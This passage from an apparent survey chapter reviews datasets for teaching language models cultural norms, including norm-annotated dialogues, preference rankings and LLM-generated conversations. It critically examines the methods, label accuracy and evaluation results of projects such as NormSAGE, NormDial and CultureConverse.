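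In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptions of behaviour can supply what surveys lack. They trained separate versions of three models for ten cultures, using CultureLLM's survey data, Wikipedia articles, NormAd's short stories about behaviour, or combinations of these. The models then judged whether texts in the cultures' languages were offensive, which depends partly on local norms.

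The researchers also measured whether each version did best on its own culture. With $M_{j,i}$ as the score of the version for culture $j$ on texts from culture $i$, they calculated

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

If the Korean version scores 30 on Korean texts and the Greek version scores 40 on the same texts, Korea contributes 30/40, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that every culture's own version scored highest on that culture's texts.

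| Model | Training data | Offensiveness score | Distinctiveness $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey | 29.6 | 0.76 |
| | NormAd | 38.4 | 0.85 |
| | Survey and NormAd | 40.9 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Survey | 39.2 | 0.81 |
| | NormAd | 37.1 | 0.79 |
| | Survey and NormAd | 40.0 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Survey | 48.1 | 0.92 |
| | NormAd | 48.3 | 0.91 |
| | Survey and NormAd | 47.7 | 0.94 |

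Adding NormAd to the survey helped Llama a lot but made little difference to the offensiveness scores of Gemma and Qwen. NormAd consistently made the versions more distinct, while Wikipedia made them slightly less distinct for Gemma and Qwen. Adding both sources left no model more distinct than the survey alone. Adilazuarda and colleagues nevertheless write that adding Wikipedia and NormAd consistently increased distinctiveness.

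Some of Llama's gain may also have little to do with culture. Before any training, 21 percent of its answers were invalid, for example because they ignored the instructions. Survey training roughly halved that share but did not improve the offensiveness score. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the idea that a model needs examples of values applied in situations. It also did not test conversation, where a model must avoid giving offence, which is harder than recognising an insult in a finished text.

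*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) instead trained models on simulated conversations and found that their answers moved closer to each culture's values. Models can apparently learn values from examples of social interaction, but there is much less evidence that they can infer from a person's values how that person would act in a specific situation, such as declining a second cup of tea.

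## Dialogues annotated for norms, compared with rankings

A conversation can show what a value survey leaves out, such as how a guest declines a second cup of tea and how the host responds. But the speakers usually don't state the norm they are following. If a guest declines twice and then accepts, a reader can't tell whether guests there are expected to decline first or whether this guest became thirsty.

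Other people's reactions are better evidence of a norm. Suppose a guest accepts the first offer, the host looks surprised, another guest jokes about it, and the first guest quickly says she was only teasing. The surprise and the joke suggest that accepting at once broke a norm, and the first guest is trying to repair the damage. In a norm-annotated dialogue, annotators record such evidence by labeling each relevant turn with the norm and whether the speaker follows or violates it. Some datasets also record who must follow the norm and how the others respond.

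### The Computational Cultural Understanding programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded research on finding norms in conversation through a 36-month programme called Computational Cultural Understanding. The agency wanted software to help American military personnel deal with people whose language and customs they don't know. According to the programme's web page, DARPA's *CCU*, the software should need "minimal-to-no training data in a local culture". Developers were to rely instead on findings from psychology and sociology, and on machine learning methods that need few labelled examples. This aim is sensible because the agency can't predict where it will next need help.

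The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed the tests. *Computational Cultural Understanding Program Evaluation Plan for Eval3* (Tong, Fiscus and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that covers text, audio and video in Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish.

| Task | What the system must produce | How NIST scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm discovery | The stretch of conversation, the norm, and "adhere" or "violate" | People check a sample of the system's output |
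| Change detection | The turning point, whether it helps or harms the conversation, and how strongly (1 to 4) | People check a sample of the system's output |
| Emotion | Which of eight emotions appear, and ratings from 1 to 1,000 for how positive and how intense the speech is | Comparison with three independent sets of human labels |
| Live assistance | Advice during a conversation between two people | An observer judges how far the pair completed their task |

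For norm discovery, each team receives conversations in which annotators have labelled certain norms. The test covers these known norms, a set of norms that the annotators keep hidden, and up to five norms that the team's system has discovered. After the test, the annotators reveal the hidden norms, and the team states which of its discoveries match them.

The main score is precision, the share of a system's detections that are correct. A system that marks ten violations and gets eight right scores 80 percent, even if the conversations contain a hundred violations. NIST planned to count missed cases only in a very small set of fully annotated documents. Teams also lose no points for discovering an incorrect norm if they leave it out when matching their norms to the hidden ones. These rules suit a search for new norms, since no annotator could list every norm in a conversation, but a high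 score would not show that a system finds most of the norms.

An earlier plan was stricter about location and more lenient about the label. *Phase 1 Evaluation Plan for Computational Cultural Understanding Program* (Fiscus, Tong and colleagues, 2023) required the stretches marked by the system and the annotators to share more than 0.2 of their combined length. If annotators marked seconds 10 to 40 and the system marked seconds 30 to 60, they shared 10 seconds out of 50, or exactly 0.2, so the detection failed. In the 2025 plan, any overlap was enough. Systems in the 2023 test also had to output "adhere" or "violate", but NIST did not score this label until later. For training data, the label matters more than the exact location, because a model trained on reversed labels will learn to do the opposite of what people expect.

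Annotators mark turning points independently of norms, so the labels do not show which remark made a conversation go wrong. A researcher could still check whether harmful turning points often occur shortly after violations of a norm. If they do, people probably care about that norm.

The live test is the closest to practical use. A person tries to complete a task with a native speaker whose language and culture they don't know. Some pairs have a human cultural interpreter, some have the software with machine translation, and some have only machine translation. The software is useful if the pairs using it do better than the pairs with only machine translation. The results of the pairs with a human interpreter provide an estimate of the best possible result.

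Both NIST documents are plans, so they give the rules of the tests but no scores. They also show that the programme still needed some local annotation. Even if a system learned a culture's norms without labelled examples, someone who knew the culture had to check what it found in each of the six languages.

### NormSAGE, an early method

Two research groups with DARPA funding used the programme's Chinese conversations and published their own results. In *NORMSAGE*, Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to infer norms from dialogue without training it for the task. They combined the programme's text messages, phone calls and online videos with transcripts of American and British television series, some about immigrant families, and split everything into five-line pieces.

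1. GPT-3 reads a piece of dialogue, with some background where available, and suggests norms that apply to it.
2. In a separate prompt, GPT-3 judges whether each suggestion is a correct or acceptable social norm and explains why.
3. GPT-3 then judges whether the conversation "entails" the norm, "contradicts" it or is irrelevant to it.
4. The software discards norms that nearly repeat earlier ones.

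The researchers turned the model's answers into two scores, using the probability $p$ that it gave to each possible word:

$$\text{correctness}=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

$$\text{relevance}=\frac{p(\text{entails})+p(\text{contradicts})}{p(\text{entails})+p(\text{contradicts})+p(\text{irrelevant})}$$

They dropped norms with a correctness score below 0.7 or a relevance score below 0.6. If GPT-3 gave 0.3 to "entails", 0.4 to "contradicts" and 0.3 to "irrelevant", the relevance would be 0.7, and the norm would stay in the collection with the conversation as an example of someone breaking it. In a scene from the British comedy *Citizen Khan*, for instance, Mr Khan keeps talking over a man who is trying to explain a booking. The method produced the norm that people should give others a chance to speak, and labelled the scene as a contradiction.

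Crowdworkers compared suggestions from NormSAGE and several other methods for 100 pieces of dialogue. They rated suggestions from the best version of NormSAGE among the best 70.4 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for the strongest method based on earlier collections of written rules. To test norms about particular cultures, the researchers hid the culture names in pairs of contradictory norms and asked people familiar with both cultures to restore them. The participants did so correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

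However, people can recognise a stereotype just as easily as a real norm. One of the norms was that Indian hosts should always offer food and drink, even if the guest declines. It came from *Outsourced*, an American production about a salesman who moves to India. The production contributed only 123 turns of dialogue. The norm may well be right, but the evidence for it consists of the scriptwriters' beliefs about India and GPT-3's output.

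GPT-3 was also a questionable tool for checking the norms it generated. On 100 norms, half of them correct, its accuracy was 81 percent. A model one sixteenth its size reached 82 percent and was better at ranking correct norms above incorrect ones. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 tends to accept text it generated.

GPT-3 did better at detecting whether people followed a given norm. On 100 examples, it chose correctly between "following", "breaking" and "irrelevant" 68 percent of the time, and 80 percent of the time when the prompt named the speaker to judge. One person often breaks a norm while another objects, so a single label for the whole exchange would be wrong for one of them, which is a good reason to label individual speakers or turns.

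The final collection has over 20,500 norms, but only 1,250 of them, about 6 percent, are specific to a culture. A model could learn a lot about being considerate from the others without learning the customs of a particular culture, such as when to refuse tea.

### Norms in 23,000 Chinese conversations

In *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, Pujari and Goldwasser (2024) gave people from the culture a larger part in the process. They started with about 23,000 Chinese conversations already labelled for emotion and, in some cases, other features. About 70 percent come from television scripts and the rest from the DARPA programme's collection of online forums and chats, though the researchers describe the whole set as real conversations.

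The pipeline has four stages.

GPT-3.5 translated each conversation into English and listed the people in it and their relationships. It then listed the Chinese norms that applied, any violations and their effects. This produced about 66,000 descriptions of norms and 39,000 of violations, together slightly fewer than the 110,000 given in the paper's abstract.

Software clusters similar descriptions. Native Chinese annotators look through the clusters, choose five to ten descriptions that belong together and define a "norm concept". They also record where it applies, who must follow it, who is affected and what a violation looks like. For "respect for authority", for example, students and subordinates must follow the norm, and teachers and managers are affected. The software then adds similar descriptions to each concept, and the annotators mark good and bad matches so that the software can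 sort the descriptions again.

A language model then labels each conversation for whether the norm is relevant and whether someone violated it. It also records the roles and, for a violation, the action and both people's emotions.

**Filtering.** Several copies of GPT-4o mini write criteria for a good label, rate each label on them and discard those that fail.

The annotators defined 35 concepts and assigned only 422 descriptions to them by hand. The software then extended their decisions to about 37,000 more descriptions. This makes good use of scarce native annotators, but it also spreads any misunderstanding in the original grouping to many conversations.

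Three graduate students born and raised in mainland China then checked 726 descriptions from 239 conversations. The table shows how many they judged correct and how well they agreed.

| What they judged | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the description is relevant to the conversation | 81.0% | 88.4% | 0.74 |
| Whether it belongs to its norm concept | 91.0% | 94.8% | 0.61 |
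| Whether the label for adherence or violation is right | 60.3% | 66.1% | 0.68 |

Pujari and Goldwasser estimate that close to 10 percent of the data is still noisy after filtering. That estimate fits the figures for relevance, but a third of the labels for adherence or violation were still wrong. The annotators agreed fairly well on adherence and violation, so most of these errors probably came from the model rather than from ambiguous cases.

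In one published example, a mother insults her son's classmate, the father defends the son, and the son asks his parents to trust him. GPT-3.5 listed a norm that children should obey their parents' decisions, but it also marked the mother as violating a norm of respecting children's choices in relationships. Both norms may exist in China today, but the second could also be an American expectation that the model applied to a Chinese family.

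In the other example, a couple expecting a baby discuss when to go to the hospital. The pipeline had attached a norm of respect for elders. The labelling model marked it relevant and assigned the roles of younger and elder family member, although no older relative takes part. The checking model then rated the labels accurate.

The researchers also tested whether the annotations help a model understand conversation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller model of their own to identify the emotion, sentiment or purpose of a turn, such as apologising or asking a question. They tried each model with and without the annotations on six tests from the three source datasets. All 12 scores were higher with the annotations, by an average of about 3.0 points out of 100 for Llama and 2.5 for the smaller model. The largest gain, from 65.6 to 71.7, came when the smaller model identified the purpose of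 turns in the forum and chat conversations.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the norms, because the added context also included the setting, facts about the speakers and a synopsis of the conversation. GPT-3.5 wrote the synopsis from the complete conversation, so it could reveal what happened later. Without the added context, Llama saw only the turns up to the one in question. Knowing that a couple will end up arguing makes it easier to recognise anger early on. A fairer test would give Llama the rest of the context in both conditions and add the norms in only one. None of the tests required a model to reply to anyone, so they also don't show whether the annotations would help it behave appropriately.

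### Choosing the fitting reply for eight cultures

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* has features of both rankings and annotated dialogues. Havaldar and colleagues showed annotators from eight countries the opening lines of 48 short conversations and asked them to choose among five replies. As in a ranking, each annotator recorded only a choice. But the situation and the speakers' relationship were fixed, and annotators were asked to choose the reply that would be most appropriate in the culture where they grew up.

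The five replies also have nearly the same content. In one conversation, an employee asks the boss about a slide deck. The mildest reply says the deck "might benefit" from less text and clearer visuals, while the harshest calls it "horribly text-cluttered" and demands an immediate revision. An annotator who picks the mildest reply is therefore judging how a boss should word the criticism, not whether it is right.

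The researchers gave five models the same task and named the country. A model's choice counted as correct if it fell within the range the country's three annotators found acceptable. The averages below are calculated from the five models' published scores.

| Country | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.2% | 56.3–70.8% |
| Netherlands | 63.8% | 56.3–72.9% |
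| Nigeria | 58.8% | 54.2–60.4% |
| China | 55.8% | 47.9–64.6% |
| Mexico | 55.8% | 45.8–66.7% |
| Japan | 52.1% | 45.8–60.4% |
| Korea | 52.1% | 47.9–56.3% |
| India | 49.2% | 43.8–54.2% |

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. The order of the scores fits that conclusion, but the scores are hard to compare because the range of replies counted as correct depends on how much the annotators disagreed. A random guess is right 20 percent of the time if all three annotators chose the same reply, but 60 percent of the time if they chose three neighbouring replies, since all three then count. India's low score could therefore mean that models misjudge Indian customs, or that the Indian annotators agreed more often, so fewer replies counted as correct. The researchers report neither an agreement coefficient nor a score for random guessing, which would help to separate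 these explanations.

With 48 conversations, a single model's score could easily be off by 7 points. The strongest models of 2026 are newer than all five models, so the gap between countries may have changed since. The conversations are also in English, which removes many of the ways a Japanese or Korean speaker would show respect.

### One situation recorded in two ways

The choice in *Culturally-Aware Conversations* ends with the reply, so the data don't show how the employee takes the criticism. Such reactions matter. In a Chinese office, for example, a manager might praise a report by Lin, a junior analyst, in front of the team. In the dialogue collection by Li and colleagues, the Chinese norm for this situation is to mention one's shortcomings and promise to learn from one's seniors.

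For a ranking, a model might write these four candidate replies for Lin.

| Reply | Text |
|---|---|
| A | "Thank you, I'm glad it was useful." |
| B | "Thank you! I worked hard on it and I'm proud of the result." |
| C | "It still has weak points. I have a lot to learn from you." |
| D | "Thanks. What should I work on next?" |

When a native annotator picks response C out of four, a dataset like Community Alignment records only that choice and any explanation she adds. As *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out, the order of the other three responses is unknown. A developer can tell that she prefers C to B, but not whether she finds B worse than A.

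The most information that one choice among four can carry is

$$\log_2 4=2\ \text{bits}$$

and it carries that much only if all four replies seemed equally likely beforehand. A complete ranking has 24 possible orders and could carry up to about 4.6 bits. Much of this may have nothing to do with the norm. If C is the only reply that follows it, the fact that the annotator did or did not choose C is worth about 0.8 bits on average.

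An annotated dialogue could continue past the reply.

| What happens | Norm in play | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The manager praises Lin's report in front of the team | None labelled | None |
| Lin thanks him and says she is proud of it | A junior plays down praise from a superior | Violates |
| The manager hesitates, and a colleague looks at the table | The same norm | Reaction: disapproval |
| Lin adds that a colleague found the main error and that she still has a lot to learn | The same norm | Adheres, repairs the violation |
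| The manager tells her not to be so modest and gives her the next report | The same norm | Reaction: approval |

The dialogue shows that the norm applies to Lin and not to the manager, that pride caused some awkwardness, that a modest remark resolved it, and how she could make one. A literal reader could misunderstand the last line, in which the manager tells Lin not to be modest but rewards her modesty. A model trained only on the ranking would have no example of this and might advise her to take him at his word.

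Labels can also carry more than 2 bits. Choosing one of 35 norm concepts carries up to 5.1 bits, and marking adherence or violation adds at most 1 more. Mistakes reduce these amounts quickly. If adherence and violation are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions, an adherence-or-violation label that is right 66.1 percent of the time, as in the Chinese pipeline, carries only about 0.08 bits. A careful choice by a native annotator can easily carry more information than a detailed label by an unreliable model.

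### Cost, coverage and judgement

At the rates in earlier projects, one human-revised pair of dialogues costs about as much as ten choices. Ten people's choices would also show whether they agree about Lin's reply, which a dialogue by one writer cannot. Buying ten choices may be the better use of the money when the developer already knows about the norm, such as modesty towards a superior. But if the developer has never heard of the norm, nobody would know which replies to show the annotators.

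Machine labelling changes the price of annotation but still requires people. Pujari and Goldwasser paid OpenAI about $400 for data collection and experiments, or less than two cents per conversation. That sum excludes the conversations, which other people had written, and the annotators' time, which members of the laboratory trade instead of paying for.

The two kinds of data also cover different situations. People can rank answers to almost anything they might ask a chatbot. Dialogues can cover conversations between people, but only those that someone has recorded or written. The Chinese collection came mostly from television drama, so a model could learn a lot from it about quarrels between parents and children, but less about uneventful talk with a neighbour.

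The source of a judgement is easier to identify in a ranking than in an annotated dialogue. Rankings in Community Alignment record the annotator's own taste, and those in CARE record the annotator's view of what suits the culture. An annotated dialogue combines the judgements of its writers and labellers. In the Chinese pipeline, scriptwriters wrote most of the lines, GPT-3.5 proposed the norms, native annotators grouped them and another model labelled who had violated them. A developer would therefore be wrong to attribute all of these steps to the judgement of Chinese people.

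Rankings are also easier to use in training. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of comparison data as ten examples in a prompt, as example answers for supervised fine-tuning, as preferred and rejected pairs for DPO, and as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning. A developer would first have to convert an annotated dialogue, and could do so by using Lin's modest remark as an example answer or pairing it with her proud one for DPO. Either way, the training example would lose much of what made the dialogue valuable, including the manager's hesitation, unless the developer kept that context in the prompt.

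### Length, tone and habit

People may prefer one response to another for reasons that have little to do with the norm. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for such reasons in seven preference datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment, in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. As in *PLURAL*, they subtracted the numbers representing one response's meaning from those representing the other's. A small neural network then reduced these differences to 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature from examples, using phrases such as "uses emojis".

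To find out which features people preferred, the researchers estimated

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma\ell)$$

where $z$ measures how much more of the feature response A has than response B, $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The researchers estimate $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the data. A positive $\beta$ means that people tended to choose responses with the feature even at equal length. Without the term for length, features related to length appeared among the preferences too.

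Formatting had one of the largest effects. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by an average of 48 percentage points, though an estimated 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs. In PRISM, a neutral, formal tone raised the chance by 9 points, and refusing to express an opinion on a controversial subject lowered it by 14.

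A model can also learn the wrong rule from a real preference. Responses in Community Alignment that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although most of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that people had rejected the subject because it was irrelevant to the question. Norms about apologies could be mislearned in a similar way. If annotators reject elaborate apologies in answers about train times, a model could learn to avoid them when it drafts a letter to an offended uncle.

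These results are correlations, so they don't prove that bullet points caused the choices, but the annotators' own explanations give some support for a causal link. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, 60.4 percent of explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33.3 percent for the same number of inactive features.

Tone is more complicated than length because many norms are about tone. An annotator who prefers formal wording for Lin's reply may be applying the very norm that a developer wants to record. But a general preference for formality doesn't show which people it applies to, so a model that learns it from PRISM could write stiffly to a user's sister as well as to a manager. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* handles this better because it deliberately varies the tone and collects answers about each relationship separately.

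How responses are generated also determines what annotators can express. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to have conversations about values. But PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment had one model write four diverse answers, which differed more in subject and values. Before paying any annotators, a developer can check how the responses differ. If they don't differ in modesty, deference or refusal, a model will learn very little about these from the rankings.

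A different weakness of dialogues is that they may show a habit instead of a norm. Suppose that in most recordings from Lin's office, people who receive praise joke about needing more coffee. A labeller might record the joke as the expected response, although nobody would mind if Lin left it out. Artificial agents that learn by copying others can make the same mistake.

To tell a habit from a norm, a labeller needs to know what happens when someone behaves differently. Ordinary recordings may contain few such cases, because people mostly follow the norms they share and are careful when they know someone is recording. Television scripts contain more, since conflict makes a better story, but a scriptwriter may exaggerate both the offence and the reaction. Asking native annotators a question such as "Would anyone mind if Lin didn't joke about coffee?" adds little cost. It takes a few seconds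 to answer, and the answer shows whether the joke is a habit or a norm more directly than another hundred recordings of it would.

This suggests using dialogues to find out which norms exist and what happens when someone breaks them, and then using rankings to measure how many people agree. Pujari and Goldwasser trained models on annotated conversations and Zhang and colleagues trained them on rankings, but neither group trained one model on both. A useful experiment would train one model on dialogues, one on rankings and one on a mixture, with the same budget for each. Native annotators who had not produced any of the data could then judge each model's replies in new situations.

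## Dialogues written by language models

A developer who cannot pay people to write and label conversations can have a language model do both. Synthetic dialogues cost very little, but a model trained on them might learn to talk like a language model instead of a person. In *SocialDial*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this by collecting both human and generated dialogues about Chinese norms and training the same models on each.

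They described every conversation with the same social factors: the norm category (greeting, request, apology, persuasion or criticism), the speakers' closeness and relative power, the formality of the occasion, the location and the topic. A norm is then a rule that depends on these factors. For example, a direct request is acceptable between family members but needs some polite wording between colleagues.

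Ten Chinese graduate students wrote the 1,563 human dialogues. They first studied definitions and sample conversations, then took an exam in which they wrote one dialogue for each norm category. Anyone who failed repeated the training. For each dialogue, the researchers assigned a norm and a topic, and the students chose the place and the relationship between the speakers.

ChatGPT wrote another 4,870 dialogues. The researchers filled a template with two roles, a place, a level of formality and a norm category. ChatGPT first listed ways to break the norm in that setting. It then wrote a dialogue on a randomly chosen topic and labelled the turns that broke the norm.

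Combining factors this way produces some strange scenes. In one published example, a son criticises his mother in a restaurant during a formal conversation about missing children. Formal conversations made up 88 percent of the generated dialogues, compared with 36 percent of the human ones. Conversations between strangers made up 6 percent of the generated dialogues and 32 percent of the human ones.

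The researchers then trained a small Chinese language model to identify the social factors and the violations, and tested it on human dialogues they had held back. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds (100 is perfect).

| What the model had to identify | Trained on human dialogues | Trained on generated dialogues | Trained on both |
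|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the speakers | 76.4 | 42.1 | 81.6 |
| Power relation | 54.5 | 45.9 | 73.4 |
| Formality | 87.3 | 42.3 | 87.8 |
| Place | 48.7 | 26.7 | 64.1 |
| Topic | 43.2 | 47.0 | 84.4 |
| Norm violation | 20.7 | 8.8 | 44.1 |

The generated dialogues did worse on everything except topic, although there were about four times as many of them. Some of this may be due to the mix of formal and informal dialogues more than to how ChatGPT writes. A model trained mostly on formal dialogues will tend to label everything formal, and a developer could correct that by requesting more informal ones.

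Adding the generated dialogues to the human ones improved results on every measure, though barely on formality. The mixed set was about five times as large as the human set alone, and nobody tested the effect of adding the same number of human dialogues instead. Even the model trained on both missed about two thirds of the norm violations. All these tests had models recognise things in a finished conversation, so they don't show whether a model would reply more appropriately.

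### The common procedure

Later projects mostly follow the same steps. *NORMDIAL*, the collection by Li and colleagues, shows them clearly.

1. **Norms.** The researchers started with five expert-written Chinese norms in each of ten categories. ChatGPT added more and then wrote American counterparts. People who had lived in each culture for over ten years corrected or removed the bad ones, which left 133 Chinese and 134 American norms.
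2. **Scenario.** ChatGPT named ten settings for each norm, each with a relationship and a place.
3. **Situation.** It expanded each setting into a short description of what is going on.
4. **Dialogue.** It wrote a conversation in which someone follows or breaks the norm.
5. **Turn labels.** It marked each turn as adhering to the norm, violating it or not relevant to it.
6. **Human review.** Annotators checked the norms, the situations, and samples of the dialogues and labels.

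The scenario and situation steps are meant to add variety. When ChatGPT wrote dialogues directly from the norm, without these steps, it repeated the same phrases more often.

The labels were the weakest part. When ChatGPT marked a turn as a violation, it was right only 54 percent of the time in Chinese and 51 percent in English. Many of the wrongly marked turns came just before the real violation and only provided context for it. A model trained to avoid every marked turn would learn to avoid many harmless remarks.

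*RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) added the repair of norm violations. It contains 9,258 Chinese dialogues, 512 written by people and 8,746 by ChatGPT. Each violation comes with an estimate of the harm it does, a better wording or advice, and an explanation. Human judges found that 96 percent of the human repairs and 87 percent of ChatGPT's solved the problem.

This dataset also gives a rough idea of how many generated dialogues it takes to replace a human one. A model trained on about 300 human dialogues identified the norm category with an F1 of 51.8, while the same model trained on all 8,746 generated dialogues reached only 39.6. The two were almost equal at deciding whether a turn broke a norm, with scores of 66.3 and 65.6. So even with about 28 generated dialogues for every human one, the model did no better on either task. That ratio may undervalue the generated dialogues, since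 the first thousand could have taught the model nearly as much as all of them did.

### Breaking a norm and making up for it

Hong, Choi and Kim (2025), in *NormGenesis*, used a newer model, GPT-4.1, to write dialogues in American English, Korean and Chinese. Their list has 12 norm categories, including condolence, compliments and leave-taking, with 10 more specific subnorms per category in each language. For every subnorm, GPT-4.1 wrote dialogues of three types. Someone follows the norm, someone breaks it, or someone breaks it and then repairs the damage. With the dialogues spread evenly, the total is

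$$3\ \text{languages}\times120\ \text{subnorms}\times3\ \text{types}\times10\ \text{dialogues}=10{,}800$$

Like the earlier example of Lin and the manager, the third type shows what people do after a mistake.

GPT-4.1's Korean drafts had faults that a reader who doesn't know Korean would miss. Speakers switched between polite and casual forms mid-conversation, and characters nodded in dialogue after dialogue. In one published example, a friend responds to an apology with "Let's be more careful next time", which sounds like a lecture when it comes from someone of the same age. The Chinese drafts had exaggerated emotions and repeated honorifics. Some drafts had perfect grammar but left out the ritual words that an apology or a condolence requires.

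To fix this, people revised a few of the model's drafts for each norm category. For each new scenario, software picked the most similar revised examples, and GPT-4.1 used them to rewrite the scenario and situation before writing dialogue. This took 1.2 rounds on average. Ratings of the language, averaged over human raters and a language model, rose from 3.59 to 4.91 out of 5 in Korean and from 3.60 to 4.93 in Chinese.

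People therefore supplied the corrected examples, checked the subnorms and identified what was wrong with the drafts. Six graduate students, four Korean and two Chinese, then evaluated the results. The researchers describe no such raters for English, apparently because they expected the model to do well in that language.

After GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, was trained on the Korean dialogues, native speakers preferred its replies to those of the untrained version in 68 percent of comparisons. In another test, on scenes where someone had broken a norm, people preferred a model trained on these dialogues to one trained on Li and colleagues' dialogues 82 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues attribute this result to the repair dialogues. But the two datasets also differ in which model wrote them and whether anyone refined the scenarios, so the test cannot separate the effect of repair from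 the effect of better writing.

### Local details in a shared plot

*SEADIALOGUES* (Al Kautsar, Candra and colleagues, 2025) covers languages that models handle much less well. It contains 32,000 dialogues in Indonesian, Javanese, Minangkabau, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Four models each wrote 1,000 dialogues per language.

GPT-4.1 mini first wrote 300 scenarios with blanks, such as a speaker describing a family trip to an unnamed place. The researchers then filled the blanks from lists for each language. In Indonesian, for example, the family might visit the rice paddies of Ubud. People chose the 100 topics, compiled the lists of places, food and personal names, and recorded which entries belong together to prevent errors such as placing Jakarta in Thailand. They also revised bad scenarios and discarded 90 of the 300 character descriptions. The researchers planned to have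 three native speakers per language rate the results, but the published human ratings cover four of the eight languages.

This method is good at keeping foreign restaurants and street names out of the dialogues. But it uses the same plot for several countries, so any difference in how people behave has to come from the model that writes the conversation. A family in Bangkok and a family in Padang can visit different places and still turn down an invitation in the same way.

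The ratings also show that an LLM judge can be badly wrong about text in a language it handles poorly. The table compares average scores from native annotators with those from a judge built on GPT-4.1 mini. The scale is 1 to 3 for fluency and 0 to 3 for cultural relevance.

| Measure | Model that wrote the dialogues | Native annotators | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese, fluency | GPT-4o mini | 2.73 | 3.00 |
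| Javanese, fluency | Aya 8B | 1.09 | 3.00 |
| Minangkabau, fluency | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.32 | 2.99 |
| Minangkabau, fluency | GPT-4o mini | 1.46 | 3.00 |
| Thai, cultural relevance | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.59 | 2.99 |
| Thai, cultural relevance | GPT-4o mini | 1.42 | 2.99 |

Annotators rated Aya's Javanese dialogues close to the minimum for fluency but 2.84 out of 3 for coherence, possibly because Aya had written readable text in the wrong language, perhaps Indonesian. The judge gave the dialogues full marks for both. In Minangkabau, the judge's fluency scores barely correlated with the annotators' (0.15).

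Native speakers gave three of the four models an average of 1.5 or less for fluency, and those three wrote 3,000 of the 4,000 Minangkabau dialogues. A developer who relied on this judge instead would conclude that Minangkabau no longer lacks dialogues. All four models were small or already dated by 2026, so current ones may do much better, but a developer would still need Minangkabau speakers to find out.

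### Simulated users with hidden taboos

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who asks an AI assistant for practical help over several turns. The dialogues cover ten places in East and Southeast Asia, from Japan to Brunei, and 58 groups within them, such as Malaysian Chinese who are Taoist or Buddhist.

To create a conversation, the researchers combine one of 348 characters with one of 420 general plots. A language model turns the pair into a detailed scenario, using passages from Wikipedia and a list of 962 taboos. It then splits the scenario into three to five stages, so that the user reveals the important facts gradually. GPT-5 mini plays the user, and the assistant must infer which customs matter only from what the user has said.

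In one example, a Malaysian Chinese father is booking a hotel room for the tea ceremony at his child's wedding. He first asks which terms to get in writing, and mentions only in his third message that he will bring incense and an altar. The hidden notes warn that incense or open flames at a hotel banquet may break safety rules and offend ritual expectations, and advise against holding major wedding rites in the seventh lunar month. GPT-5 mini reads the whole conversation and these notes, then scores the assistant's help from 1 to 5.

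The dataset has 14,610 test scenarios and 274,295 training dialogues. In the training dialogues, the assistant also sees the hidden notes, so that it gives better advice for other models to learn from.

People curated the taboos and checked the judge, GPT-5 mini. For the check, 42 annotators matched by region and language rated 1,250 dialogues, less than half a percent of the dataset, with three ratings per dialogue. The judge's scores were within one point of the human consensus 90.1 percent of the time, while pairs of annotators were within one point of each other 87.5 percent of the time. The judge's average error was 0.581 points, while two annotators differed by 0.727 points on average.

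These figures seem to show that the judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other. But the comparison favours the judge, because a consensus of three ratings contains less random error than a single rating. If the consensus is an average and annotators' errors are independent, a judge exactly as error-prone as one annotator would differ from it by about

$$0.727\times\frac{\sqrt{1+\tfrac13}}{\sqrt{1+1}}\approx0.59$$

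GPT-5 mini's error is almost the same as that of one annotator from the region, so it is probably about as reliable. This is still useful because an annotator costs far more. But scoring within one point of the consensus is a loose standard on a five-point scale, because a judge that gave every dialogue a 4 would meet it whenever the consensus was between 3 and 5.

The annotators also rated only dialogues in which the assistant had seen the hidden notes. GPT-5 mini wrote the assistant's side of the dialogues the researchers later used for training, and it may have done so for all the rated ones. If so, the human check cannot show whether GPT-5 mini, as judge, favours its own style over that of other companies' models. GPT-5 mini, which also played the user, ranked first among the 18 assistants tested. That ranking may well be right, but the human check does not confirm it.

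### A model can write only the norms it knows

In all these projects, a model wrote the conversations, and in most of them it also wrote or extended the list of norms. This is circular, because a model that has never learned when a Minangkabau guest may leave the table cannot show this in a dialogue, however many dialogues it generates.

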